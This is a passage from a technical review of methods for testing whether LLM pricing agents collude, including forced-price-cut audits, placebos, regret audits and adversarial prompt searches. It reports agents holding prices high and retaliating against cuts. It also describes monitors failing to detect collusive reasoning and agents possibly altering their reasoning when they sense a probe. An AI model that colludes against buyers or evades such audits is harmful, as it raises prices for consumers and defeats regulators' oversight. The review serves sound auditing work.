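This seems to conflict with Fish and colleagues' finding that agents told to prefer earlier profit priced as before, but the instructions were different. A seller can prefer earlier profit and still care a great deal about next month, whereas a seller with a discount factor of 0 gives next month's profit no weight.

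Even so, putting a discount factor in the prompt does not make a language model behave like the impatient seller of economic theory. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, in five runs per condition, two sellers prompted to be impatient charged about 1.05, barely above cost. A seller that cared only about the current period would charge 1.33 against a rival at 1.05 and more than triple its profit. The instruction changed the agents' behaviour a great deal, but evidently not just by setting their discount factor.

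A percentage above the Nash price can be a misleading measure of collusion. When both GPT-5-mini sellers were patient, they charged 2.31, or 57 per cent above the Nash price. When only one was patient, the pair charged 2.00, or 36 per cent above it, which the study counts as weaker collusion. But 2.31 is far above the monopoly price of 1.93, so if both sellers charge it, their profit index is only about 0.14, compared with about 0.97 at 2.00. Making one seller impatient lowered the price and brought the pair close to the profits of a perfect cartel.

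A long-run goal is a sensible default because it makes coordination more likely and is what most firms would ask for. The tester should also run a version in which the sellers have different goals, because a real rival may be trying to gain market share or survive the quarter.

### Access to rivals' prices

A seller that cannot see its rivals' prices may not notice a price cut, and a cut that nobody notices goes unpunished. Keppo and colleagues work out how this changes the patience a cartel needs. If rivals notice a cut with probability ρ and then return to the Nash price for good, cutting is unprofitable when

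δ ≥ gain/(gain + ρ × loss)

Here the gain is the extra profit in the period of the cut, and the loss is the difference between cartel profit and Nash profit in each later period. In the four-seller cartel from the first section, the gain is 0.154 and the loss is 0.12. The threshold is 0.56 if rivals notice every cut, 0.72 if they notice half and 0.93 if they notice one in ten.

In the experiment, one seller saw both sellers' past prices and the other saw only its own. The average price fell to 1.58, 7 per cent above the Nash price. In the run the study describes in detail, the uninformed seller kept its price at 1.60 even when its rival tried higher prices. The informed seller then settled at 1.55 and took the extra buyers.

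The study attributes the lower price to unequal information, but it has no condition in which both sellers lack the data. Bichler and colleagues ran that condition in a similar market. Hiding rivals' prices from both agents lowered the average price index from 0.97 to 0.56, although individual runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93. Missing information can therefore lower prices even when both sellers are equally informed.

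Hiding prices also conceals less in a simulation than it would in a real market, because sellers still see their own sales and, in most of these simulations, demand never changes at random. In the four-seller cartel, the most profitable price cut reduces each rival's sales from 19 to 10 per cent of buyers. Without random changes in demand, only a rival's price can cause such a drop. To learn what hiding prices would achieve in a real market, a tester has to add realistic swings in demand.

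Whether the usual setting, in which agents see every price, creates unrealistic coordination depends on the market being imitated. Online shops post their prices, so a test that hides them could miss real coordination. In markets for rents or freight contracts, rivals' terms are often private, so showing every price could produce coordination that real sellers could not achieve.

### What the agent reads and how it answers

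Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of connecting the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, to a market. In the first, which is Fish and colleagues' version, the agent reads a raw list of past periods that includes the rival's prices. In the second, the agent doesn't see the rival's price and reads a summary with one row for each price it has tried, giving its average sales and profit at that price. Every 25 or 50 periods, it assigns a probability to each of 21 prices, and the program draws prices from that distribution until the next decision. A firm might choose the second version because it needs far fewer calls to the model.

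Both versions competed against copies of themselves in a market where the cheapest seller won every buyer. The good cost 0.10 to make, and buyers would pay up to 0.36. Agents with raw histories ended at an average market price of 0.32, which left buyers 15 per cent of the gains from trade. Agents with summaries ended at 0.113, one step above cost, which left buyers 95 per cent.

The two versions differ in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues changed each component separately in the two-seller logit market. Each row of the table averages five runs.

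| Change from the raw-history version | Price index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Agent picks from a list of 21 prices | 1.09 |
| Agent gives probabilities for the 21 prices | 1.07 |
| Rival's price hidden | 0.56 |
| History summarised by price | 0.53 |
| Summarised history and hidden rival price | 0.31 |
| Summary, hidden price and probabilities | 0.24 |
| All of these, with one decision every 50 periods | 0.14 |

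Changing what the agents read made them compete, but asking them for probabilities did not. A likely reason is that a summary sorted by price loses the order of events, so an agent cannot see that its own price cut came just before its rival's. The agents' notes fit this explanation. With raw histories and visible prices, 98 per cent of the notes discussed the rival's behaviour or how to respond to it, compared with at most 6 per cent with summaries and hidden prices.

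Bichler and colleagues chose the 25-period version from a set of candidates partly because copies of it played close to equilibrium against one another, so its low prices in self-play are unsurprising. The 50-period version is better evidence of competitive behavior. They chose it for high profits and high prices, after removing the candidates that learned worst, and it still ended at 0.113.

Shortening the agent's memory did not have the same effect. Agents that saw only the last five periods in raw form and picked from the list of 21 prices had a price index of 1.13. In a small pilot, *Sticky Collusion* erased the memories and messages of sellers in a double auction after 20 rounds. The sellers read the public record of trades and asked the old price for all ten remaining rounds. A tester who wants agents without a memory therefore has to remove past prices from everything the agents can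 read, including the market's records.

Raw histories are a good default for a test meant to reveal coordination. Testing one version of an agent and deploying another is a serious mistake. For example, a retailer could test an agent that reads summaries, find prices near the competitive level, and later give the agent the full price history to improve its forecasts. The test result would no longer apply, even though the model and instructions were unchanged.

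### Same model or different models

Almost every early test used copies of a single model. Lee tested eleven combinations of four models in the four-seller market, running each combination 20 times for 200 periods. The models were the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude captured 79 per cent of the gain from monopoly, Gemini 72 per cent, DeepSeek 24 per cent and GPT none, because its prices drifted too high to be profitable.

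The other seven combinations mixed models, using either two models with two sellers each or all four models with one seller each. The table compares each mixed market with the average of the single-model markets for the same models.

| Models in the market | Profit index | Average of single-model markets | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 |
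| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 |

Across all runs, the index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a gap that chance could easily produce. Two-model markets that included Gemini did better than the average of their two models, and those without it did worse. Few of these differences are statistically significant on their own, so the pattern across rows matters more than any single row.

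Lee traces the pattern to the first 30 periods. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price of 2.05. The sellers then undercut one another until Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing their prices, and market prices stayed roughly at that level. Because Gemini started and settled at the highest prices, it led its partners to settle at higher prices too. When one Gemini seller faced three different rivals, they brought its price down instead, and half of those markets ended near the Nash price.

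If early prices matter this much, details that suggest an opening price may matter too. In another pilot for *Sticky Collusion*, new agents opened near the highest price the prompt mentioned, which was above the monopoly price. Lee's prompt may have had a similar effect, since it allowed prices from 0 to 5. A tester can check for this effect by changing the stated range or setting the first few prices for the agents.

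A single model can also keep prices across the whole market from settling. Prices settled in 102 of Lee's 120 runs without GPT, but in only 11 of the 100 runs with it. GPT kept moving its price slightly towards its rivals' prices, and they kept responding.

Self-play can therefore understate or overstate the profits a model would earn against other models. DeepSeek sellers had a profit index of only 0.24 when tested against each other, which might reassure a retailer, but 0.87 when they shared a market with Gemini. Claude sellers' index fell from 0.79 in self-play to 0.27 against DeepSeek.

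### Who leads and who profits

In Lee's two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Gemini by pricing just below it. DeepSeek also earned more than Claude, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT. Leaving GPT aside, Gemini raised prices most and earned least. Older theories of price leadership predict this, because the leader holds the price up for everyone while its followers take the extra sales. In the market with all four models, however, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

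A model that leads does not always earn less as a result. Keppo and colleagues describe a run in which the leader, a model with 32 billion parameters (a measure of its size), cut its price to about 1.75 after its follower, with 14 billion, had settled near 1.80. At those prices the larger model earns about 15 per cent more.

How a model is connected to the market can also determine who profits. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, a Gemini agent with raw histories faced a Gemini agent that read summaries and gave probabilities. Both could see the other's price. The agent with raw histories stayed at the price ceiling for the last 100 periods. The other matched it two-thirds of the time, charged one step less the rest of the time, and took 66 per cent of the profit. In other single runs, the agent with raw histories profited most. An investigator should therefore not assume that the seller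 with the highest profit organised the high prices, or that the seller that raised them gained the most.

### Why studies of mixed markets disagree

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile, but Lee finds that mixing models does not by itself reduce collusion. Lee also describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues of markets where two firms choose quantities. In that study, which had 90 runs per condition, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

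The disagreement is partly about what counts as a difference between sellers. Keppo and colleagues mostly gave copies of one model different goals or different data. Their closest test to Lee's experiment paired models of different sizes. Prices in that test were 21 per cent above Nash, compared with 22 per cent for identical sellers. The main change was that prices took 458 periods to settle instead of 195.

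The studies also use different baselines. Keppo and colleagues compare a patient and an impatient seller with two patient ones, the more collusive of the two matching pairs. Lee compares a mixed market with the average of the matching ones. By that standard, mixing patient and impatient sellers had almost no effect on prices. Two patient sellers charged 1.80, two impatient ones charged 1.47, and the mixed pair charged 1.62, close to the average of 1.64. With GPT-5-mini, the mixed pair charged 2.00, well above the average of 1.68. Lee's baseline is useful for testing whether variety itself disrupts coordination, but Keppo and colleagues' baseline is more useful to a regulator deciding whether to break up a market of identical patient sellers.

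The clearest support for the idea that variety disrupts coordination comes from pairing an LLM agent with a Q-learner that had already trained against another Q-learner. Prices never settled, and ended at least 2 per cent above Nash when the Q-learner had stopped learning and at least 8 per cent above when it continued. Keppo and colleagues suggest that a Q-learner cannot interpret the LLM agent's cooperative signals. But Calvano and colleagues' trained Q-learners also lost most of their profits when paired with Q-learners they had not trained with. The Q-learner may therefore have failed to coordinate because its partner was new, regardless of the partner's software. Pairing it with a Q-learner from a separate training run would help to settle this.

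Pairing an agent with a different kind of software can make coordination easier. Bichler and colleagues paired an LLM agent with a simple program that always charged one step less than the agent's last price, and both ended close to the monopoly price. The agent had little reason to cut its price, since the program would undercut the new one too. Against a learner that uses the rival's price to work out what each price it didn't choose would have earned, the same kind of agent had a price index of 0.04. Testing against one different program is therefore not enough to show that variety protects buyers.

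### How long to run the market

For LLM agents, a few hundred periods are often enough. Most of Lee's Claude markets settled on a price within 15 periods, and in a 300-period pilot the last 50 periods looked almost the same as periods 151 to 200. But the four-seller markets of Keppo and colleagues took 542 periods on average to settle, including the 100 periods of agreement their rule requires. A 300-period test would have ended before those markets settled.

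Learners that work by trial and error need far longer to settle. Bichler and colleagues ran seven standard learning methods in all 28 possible pairings, including each method against itself, for ten million periods in the market where the cheapest seller wins every buyer. Prices ended at the competitive level in 25 pairings. When both learners could work out what other prices would have earned, the pair settled within 10,000 periods. When neither could, the median time was about 640,000 periods, which is 73 years at one price change an hour, and the slowest pair took about four million periods.

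A tester who stopped such a market after 2,000 periods would find high prices and might report collusion, although the learners were still experimenting and would eventually compete. Stopping early can also hide a cartel, since Q-learners may need hundreds of thousands of periods to form one. The tester should report both how the learners eventually behave and what buyers pay during the time a firm would realistically use the software.

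Some researchers save time by ending a run once prices settle, as Keppo and colleagues did. Lee decided against this after the pilot showed that it would cut off late changes, more often for some models than for others. Bichler and colleagues also saw late changes. In one run, an LLM agent held its price high for about 200 periods while a learner undercut it, then gave up, and both prices fell sharply. In another, four LLM agents failed to hold a high price at first but all stayed at the ceiling from period 74.

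The tester should count decisions as well as periods. An agent that chooses once every 50 periods makes only two choices in the last 100 periods, so a steady price over that stretch is weak evidence that the agent has settled.

### The minimum set of variations

Testing every combination of design choices is rarely practical. Keppo and colleagues needed 2,235 hours of computing for 100 runs. At that rate, testing every combination of two settings for each of seven choices, with ten runs per combination, would take more than three years if done one run after another. A tester can instead start from the version the firm plans to use and vary one choice at a time. The tester still needs to try a few combinations, because some choices reinforce each other. For example, hiding prices and summarising the history together lowered prices more than either did alone.

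| Choice | Usual setting | Effect of varying it | Minimum variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sellers | Two | Coordination often weakens with more sellers, but some models sustain it with four or more | The real number, one fewer and one more, with new benchmarks for each |
| Models | Copies of one model | Mixing can raise or lower prices, depending on the models | Self-play, the likeliest rival models, one simple pricing rule and one standard learner |
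| Patience | Long-run profit for all | Short-run goals lower prices, but mixed goals can raise profits | All long-run, all short-run and mixed |
| Rivals' prices | Visible to all | Hiding them usually lowers prices, though results vary widely | Visible to all, to some and to none, with random demand |
| History | Raw list of periods | A summary roughly halves the price index | The planned version and a raw list |
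| Form of answer | One price each period | Little effect on its own | The planned version and one price each period |
| Memory | Up to 100 periods plus notes | A five-period history did not lower prices | Full, short and erased, with and without public price records |
| Length | 200 to 300 periods | Short runs can create or hide high prices | At least one set of runs several times longer, with no early stopping |

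## Testing whether high prices are enforced

Varying the test market shows when prices rise, but a tester also needs to know whether rivals enforce the high prices. In a successful cartel no member cuts its price, so the records of prices and profits don't show what would happen if one did.

Tran and Yu get around this by forcing a price cut. Calvano and colleagues had already done this with Q-learners, but those agents had finished learning and always made the same choice in the same situation. A language model's answers are partly random, so its price might fall after a forced cut just by chance. Tran and Yu therefore propose an audit that compares two copies of one market that differ only in the cut.

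### A forced cut, step by step

The test has five steps:

1. Run the market and save its state, including every agent's price history and notes.
2. Copy it. In the copy, replace one agent's price for a single period, either with a price 10 per cent lower or with whatever price would earn that agent most in that period.
3. Let both versions run for another four to eight periods, using the same random draws in each.
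4. Divide the fall in the rival's price by the size of the cut, and compare the result with how far a seller that only maximises current profit would have followed.
5. Compare the cutting agent's total profit in the two versions to see whether the cut paid.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 in the two-seller pricing market, and the tester makes one of them charge 1.63 in a copy of the market. In the next period, the rival charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original. Its response per unit is (1.81 − 1.63)/(1.81 − 1.63) = 1, which means it fully matched the price cut. If it had charged 1.81 in both versions, its response would have been 0.

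A response above 0 is not by itself evidence of punishment, because a seller that maximises only current profit also lowers its price when its rival does, though by less. If the rival cuts its price from 1.81 to 1.63, such a seller's most profitable price falls from about 1.618 to 1.541. This is a fall of 0.077 for a cut of 0.18, or 0.43 per unit. The benchmark uses only the change in the most profitable price, not its level, because a seller charging 1.81 is already above its most profitable price for the period.

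The last step is to add up profits. At 1.81, each seller earns 0.328 per period. The seller that cuts its price earns 0.367, a gain of 0.039. In the next period it returns to 1.81, and if its rival then charges 1.63, it earns 0.230, a loss of 0.098. With next period's profit weighted at 0.95, the cut changes its total profit by 0.039 − 0.95 × 0.098 = −0.054, a loss of about a quarter of one period's Nash profit. The table shows this result beside those for two milder reactions, assuming that prices return to 1.81 afterwards.

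| Rival's reaction to the cut | Rival's next price | Response per unit | Gain from the cut, in Nash profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.81 | 0 | +0.18 |
| Follows as a seller maximising current profit would | 1.73 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Matches | 1.63 | 1 | −0.24 |

This cut is unprofitable if the rival matches it for even one period. But it is also unprofitable if the rival reacts only out of ordinary self-interest, so at these prices the size of the rival's response is better evidence of enforcement than whether the cut is profitable.

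Sharing the random draws works well only if the model's host allows it. Tran and Yu checked this by running pairs of copies with no price cut in either. With a model on their own servers, the two copies gave the same answer in 94 to 98 per cent of calls. Through OpenAI's interface, which does not guarantee repeatable answers, they agreed in only 23 to 45 per cent of calls. The average difference between copies was close to zero in both cases, so the extra randomness makes the measured response less precise but does not bias it. The whole test needs about as many model calls as the original run.

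### Checks on the test itself

Even a response above the benchmark does not prove that an agent is punishing price cuts. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, lowered its price by 0.51 for each unit that a rival's price was forced down, significantly more than a seller maximising current profit would. Tran and Yu then ran a placebo, an agent that cannot collude, by telling the same model that only the current period's profit counted. It had no reason to punish but still lowered its price by 0.48 per unit, so the response was a habit of following prices. A placebo was also used in the Kyle trading market, where Q-learners that valued later profit held back 86 per cent as much as a perfect cartel would. Q-learners that ignored later profit, and so could not be deterred by punishment, held back even more.

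Changing the currency exposes agents that follow a fixed rule. If the tester multiplies every amount of money in the pricing market by ten, the Nash price becomes 14.73 and the monopoly price 19.25. Nothing else changes, so any equilibrium, collusive or not, keeps its price index. An agent that always adds 0.50 to its cost charges 1.50 in the original market, which gives an index of 0.06 and looks competitive. With the larger amounts, it charges 10.50 and its index drops to −0.94.

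In a trading market, the tester can change the depth, meaning the volume of noise trading. Four times as much noise should lead informed traders to place orders four times as large. Two Qwen3-8B traders increased theirs by only 16 per cent. On a scale where 0 is the Nash outcome and 1 a perfect cartel, the pair scored −5.1 in the thin market and 1.4 in the deep one. A tester who tried only one depth would have reported either intense competition or a cartel, even though the traders were barely responding to depth.

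An unchanged index is much weaker evidence, because an agent that always charges twice its cost has the same index in any currency, even if it ignores its rival.

Positive controls, which are agents known to punish, show whether the test can detect punishment. Tran and Yu told Qwen3-8B sellers to hold the monopoly price and to answer any clear price cut with one period at the Nash price. The test measured a response of 1.72 per unit, and the cut lost money. Q-learners in the same market had a response of 1.3. The Q-learners also cut their prices when the tester forced a rival to raise its price, so they were punishing any departure from the usual price, even one that did not threaten them.

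In one control, the test failed to detect punishment by traders who were instructed to punish but could see only the total of all orders. They often punished random noise, and their response to a real deviation was 0.06 per unit of the asset's value, too small to distinguish from zero. The response was 0.34 when they could see a rival's orders. Finding no punishment among other agents who see only the total is therefore weak evidence that they don't punish.

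### What training taught small models

Tran and Yu used the audit to test how an agent's training partner affects its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, in the two-seller pricing market. Their program ran the same stretch of market eight times and made the model more likely to repeat choices that earned more than the eight-run average. Before training, the model charged far more than the monopoly price, earned 13 per cent of the Nash profit and did not respond to its rival.

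In self-play, the agent soon learned to charge its cost plus 0.50, close to the Nash price, and still did not respond to its rival's prices. A copy of the agent never systematically undercuts it, so this training does not reward reacting to price cuts.

Next, they trained the agent against a program that always charged whatever the agent had charged in the period before. Against this rival, a price cut attracts extra buyers for one period, but the rival then matches it and the agent loses more than it gained. The agent learned to keep its price at the monopoly level.

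The third training rival was a cheater. It charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10 to 25 per cent in about half of all periods. The agent could stop the cheating for ten periods by starting a price war, with a price well below both the Nash price and the cheater's. It never learned to do this, and instead learned to match the cheater's last price.

Tran and Yu then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself and forced a 10 per cent price cut. The last row of the table shows the first of nine training runs against the cheater.

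| Trained against | Price | Profit relative to Nash | Response per unit (benchmark) | Gain from the cut, in Nash profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 (0.41) | −0.08 |
| A rival that copies its price | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 (0.37) | +0.39 |
| A rival that cheats | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 (0.36) | −0.18 |

Of the two pairs at 2.00, only the one trained against the cheater enforces its price. The agent trained against the copying rival learned to avoid being punished for cuts but not to punish them, because that rival never cut first. A tester needs to measure both whether a cut loses money and whether the rival reacts to it. In the self-play row, the cut lost money without any reaction, because a price of 1.50 is too low for a cut of that size to be profitable.

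The audit can also show which agent enforces the high price. When an agent trained against the copying rival shared a market with one trained against the cheater, both charged 2.00. The first agent lost 0.49 of a Nash profit when it cut its price, because the second matched the cut. When the second agent cut its price, the first did not respond, and the second gained 0.40 of a Nash profit.

Training against the cheater did not reliably produce enforcers. In seven of the nine runs, the copies held the high price and fully matched a 10 per cent cut, but the cut lost money in only four of those seven, and only narrowly in two of the four. In the remaining two of the nine runs, the copies' prices fell to cost or below in many or all sessions. With so few runs, the true share of enforcing pairs could be anywhere from 14 to 79 per cent. Slightly larger or different small models enforced a high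 price in three of nine runs. A different training algorithm produced enforcement in all three of its runs, though narrowly in one.

The enforcement was also weak. A price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price of 1.925, so a small cut helps both sellers. In the first run, cuts of 2 and 5 per cent were profitable even though the copy matched them, while a cut of 20 per cent led to a large loss.

For cuts of about 10 per cent, the test's result can depend on how many periods the tester counts. Such a cut gains 0.395 of a Nash profit, and being matched in the next period costs 0.434. If the two copies take turns making the cut, the seller's gains and losses alternate. Over nine periods, five gains and four losses leave the seller with a net gain of 0.20. If the exchange never ended, the seller would lose 0.18 overall. A tester should therefore try several sizes of cut and report the result over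 more than one time span.

The timing of a forced price cut also matters. The price war would have earned more than matching, but in each run the agent tried it at most 23 times in about 40,000 answers to a cheat. Tran and Yu forced it into one answer in ten and trained the agent as if it had chosen those answers. The agent then learned the war in all four runs, but mostly for situations like those in training. In one run, the copies answered a 20 per cent cut with a war in period 3 but not in period 51. Their prompt showed the period number, and no training session had lasted beyond period 16. In two other runs, the war appeared only or was much stronger when the sellers had been charging the monopoly price before the cut. A test that forced a single cut at the end of a long session would have missed some of these wars.

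### GPT-5.2 and other prompted models

Most firms would use a model as its developer supplies it, with a prompt and no further training. Tran and Yu tested nine such models in the pricing market, and only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. They gave it Fish and colleagues' profit prompt and ran eight sessions of 100 periods. It matched a 10 per cent cut almost exactly, lowering its own price by 1.01 for each unit of the cut, against a benchmark of 0.37. The response was still at least 0.77 when the three cuts in each session were counted as a single observation.

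But only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices. One settled above the monopoly price, two settled at low prices, one had two very different prices, and two were still falling at the end. Average profit was 14 per cent above the Nash level, a difference that chance could explain. A tester who looked only at average profit would have missed that the agent reliably responds to price cuts.

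One of the cartel-like sessions settled at 1.81, the price in the worked example. Tran and Yu built a placebo version of it with the same prices, history and plans, changing only the sentence about the agent's goal so that future profit no longer counted. The response to a cut dropped from a full match to 0.40, about what a seller maximising current profit would show. The agent still read a plan to match cuts, but followed it only when future profit counted. This is good evidence that the matching was strategic, although it comes from four cuts in one session, which they picked because of its prices. The cuts also lost about as much money in the placebo as in the original, so the conclusion depends on the size of the response.

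The other eight models reached a wide range of prices without enforcing them. With Tran and Yu's own prompt, the average price index ranged from 0.26 to 2.02 depending on the model. Switching to the larger currency unit changed the index for nearly all of them, which suggests the models were fixing on particular numbers. There was no sign of punishment in the trading market either. Of 140 tests on traders not instructed to punish, two showed a significant response, and chance alone would produce about three.

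### Looking for enforcement in ordinary records

Forcing a cut requires a market that the tester can copy. Three other methods need only what the agents have already done or written.

One test is whether a seller's price follows its rival's earlier price. Fish and colleagues regressed each seller's price on both sellers' previous prices. A positive coefficient on the rival's price would be consistent with a seller that responds to price cuts by cutting its own price. For GPT-4, the coefficient was 0.10 with the profit prompt and 0.02 with the sales prompt. But competing sellers also follow one another's prices. Tran and Yu ran the same regression on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, after telling it that future profit did not count. The coefficient was 0.21, twice GPT-4's figure with the profit prompt, even though the agent had no reason to punish a rival's price cuts. The method also fails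 when a cartel works perfectly. If both sellers charge 2.00 in every period, their prices never vary, so the regression can't estimate how one responds to the other.

Another method is to read the agents' reasoning, though Lee and Park found that the accuracy of this reasoning does not indicate whether a model colludes. They extracted each model's claims about cause and effect, such as that a rival's price affects its own, and compared them with the influences that a statistical analysis found in the market data. A score of 1 means complete agreement. In two-seller markets, GPT-5 had the highest score of nine models, 0.94, and a profit index of 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest profit index, 0.98, but a score of 0.68.

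Lee and Park are probably right that a monitor should not rely on models' written reasoning alone, but their scores are only indirect evidence. The scores measure how accurately models described their pricing, and a monitor could recognise a plan to keep prices high even if other parts of the description are wrong. Lee and Park acknowledge that a regulator could identify coordination from the Claude models' reasoning alone. Because they measured collusion by profit, their results do not show whether written reasoning reveals a willingness to punish.

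The forced cuts allow a more direct comparison of what models write with what they do. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses, and it did retaliate. Some open models mentioned them in up to 16 per cent of responses but never retaliated. When Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders send each other messages, about four-fifths of the relevant messages proposed acting together, but no trader responded when its partner deviated. Agents can also punish without writing about it. The small models that learned to match the cheater gave only a price, so they left no reasoning to read. In their survey of trading agents, Ren and colleagues rank an agent's account of itself as the weakest kind of evidence, below records of its orders and tests that rerun its decisions. A written plan to punish is a good reason to force a price cut and check whether the agent retaliates.

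The remaining method looks for missed profit. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose that a seller should count as non-collusive if its prices are close to the most profitable ones given what its rivals charged. They measure this with swap regret, which they call calibrated regret. The auditor uses logs from software already in use and can examine one seller without access to its rivals' programs. The logs do not show what would have sold at other prices, so the seller has to vary its price at random and record the probabilities it used. The original method required every available price to have some chance of being chosen. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop this requirement by assuming the worst about prices the seller never tried.

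A seller with a high price can pass the audit if the auditor is unsure of its costs. The sellers at 1.81 could each have earned 12 per cent more by charging 1.62 while the rival stayed at 1.81. That regret is large enough for both to fail the audit. But if the product cost 1.39 rather than 1, then 1.81 would be each seller's most profitable price, so an auditor who cannot rule out a cost of 1.39 has to pass them both. In the 2025 study's simulations, Q-learners with high prices failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but passed when the auditor allowed for costs far above the true ones.

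Ordinary regret, measured against the best single price, would be too weak a standard for an audit. Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which one seller leads another, a learner that minimises ordinary regret, into charging high prices for a substantial share of the time. Both sellers profit, and both would pass an audit based on ordinary regret.

Even with known costs, regret does not measure enforcement. In both of the trained pairs at 2.00, each seller could earn 31 per cent more by charging about 1.69 while the other stayed put. Both pairs would fail the audit, and the result would not show which pair would punish a price cut. Some agents that would punish a cut would also pass. In one of Tran and Yu's runs with a larger model, the copies matched every forced cut in full but had started near the Nash price and stayed there, so their regret would be low. This is consistent with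 the audit's purpose, since the 2025 study stresses that it assesses a particular run and not the algorithm. In a real market that nobody can copy, regret is still the more practical measure, and a seller that fails the audit has at least passed up profit for a reason worth investigating.

### What a forced cut can miss

An agent might overlook a single price cut and punish only repeated ones. Tran and Yu point out that a test of one-period deviations would miss such an agent. Forcing the cut to last several periods would help, but the tester would then need a new benchmark, because sellers that are not colluding also react to a lasting cut. Lee and Park add that an agent might change its reasoning when it detects a probe. A sudden, unexplained 10 per cent cut may be fairly easy to recognise as a probe.

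Access is a bigger obstacle for a regulator. The tester needs a copy of each agent, including its notes, and a market in which to run it. For software already in use, Tran and Yu suggest building a replica of the market, or forcing price cuts in some real markets and comparing those with similar markets. Forcing price cuts gives less precise results and requires the firm to accept their cost.

Their training results also come from models with at most 4 billion parameters, trained for at most a few hundred rounds in two-player markets. GPT-5.2 was the only proprietary model they tested on pricing. They did not test leading models from other developers, or agents that use tools. The finding that prompted models rarely punish therefore mostly describes small open models, and the one exception was by far the most capable model in the pricing tests.

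### Harm without enforcement

In the two-seller market, buyers who pay 2.00 lose more than 60 per cent of the surplus they would have at the Nash price. The loss is the same whether the pair of sellers punishes price cuts or not, so a tester should report prices and consumer surplus whatever the forced cuts show.

Knowing whether high prices are enforced helps mainly in choosing a remedy. A new seller that undercuts agents trained against the copying rival keeps the extra profit, so one competitor that experiments with its prices could bring the market price down. Agents that match cuts would take that profit away unless the newcomer's cut was small. Hiding rivals' prices could stop the matching, as with Q-learners, but agents that ignore their rivals need to be retrained or replaced. In the session that Tran and Yu rebuilt, changing the sentence about GPT-5.2's goal was enough to end the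 matching.

A high price may last even if nobody enforces it. A seller has to try a price cut to find out that it is profitable, and the agents trained against the copying rival had learned not to try. If every seller in a market used that software, buyers could keep paying 2.00 even though no seller would punish a cut.

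## Searching for the worst case instead of waiting for it

A forced price cut shows how one group of agents behaves with its current prompt and training. An adversarial operator could change the prompt, retrain the agents or give them different partners until they coordinated. An ordinary simulation reveals little about this because it samples typical behaviour instead of searching for the conditions that produce harm.

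The wait can be long. If one market in 20 becomes a cartel, the chance of seeing at least one cartel in n independent runs is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If one market in 20 becomes a cartel, a tester has a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one cartel in 20 independent runs, and needs 59 runs to raise that chance to 95 per cent. If only one market in 100 becomes a cartel, reaching 95 per cent takes 299 runs. More runs don't help if they all use a prompt that never leads to a cartel. A different prompt might produce one, even if the change is as small as the one between Fish and colleagues' two prompts.

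An adversarial test searches for conditions under which the agents coordinate harmfully. The tester chooses a measure of harm, then runs a search with a limited budget for instructions or training that raise the sellers' joint profit. The tester then tries the result in markets that weren't used in the search, adds and removes communication, replaces partners, removes the incentive and applies the planned safeguards.

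### Fixing the measure of harm

Joint profit is a sensible target for the search because it is what an operator would want, but it is a poor measure of harm. In the four-seller market from the first section, a search that maximizes joint profit would stop near the monopoly price of 2.054, although buyers lose far more at a price of 3.00. So the tester should record consumer surplus for every prompt the search tries, including those it rejects.

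A measure can also count harmless markets as harmful. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, grade collusion by how much each firm specialises in one good and how much one firm dominates each good. In the market they adapted from Lin and colleagues, two firms that compete each make 46.7 units of the good they produce cheaply and 26.7 of the other. They note that Lin and colleagues' firms often settled at about 80 and 5, which would receive the highest grade, "severe". But the firms would sell 85 units of each good at a price of 57.5, below the competitive price of 63.3, and each would earn slightly less than under competition. A search that maximised this grade could find markets in which buyers are better off than under competition.

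### Letting a search rewrite the instructions

*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) automated the search. Two LLM agents each sold one product in several simulated markets. Both received the same general guidance, which started blank. After each round, another language model read the full records and rewrote the guidance to improve profits. It had to leave out numbers and details of particular markets, and it could not use the guidance to pass secret messages.

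After three rounds, prices were steadier and the two agents' profits were more equal. Each agent's profit was also closer to the monopoly level than before the search (p = 0.03). Total profit did not rise significantly in any round. The search seems to have made coordination more reliable but not more profitable, perhaps because the agents were already charging more than the competitive price before the search began. The evidence is modest because the p-value comes from one of several comparisons.

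Giving both sellers the same guidance represents the case where one operator controls both sellers or one software vendor advises both. An operator with only one seller could rewrite only that seller's prompt. A tester should run the search that matches the threat model, and preferably both searches.

The search can also change the agents' training. The 2026 position paper *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports experiments with DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers could steer this reasoning towards either extreme collusion or strong competition. Another language model could not tell the two apart by reading it, so a search has to score agents by what they do.

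A failed search is weak evidence that there is nothing harmful to find. For example, Tran and Yu's small models missed a profitable price war until the researchers forced it into some of the models' answers.

### Confirming the result in unseen markets

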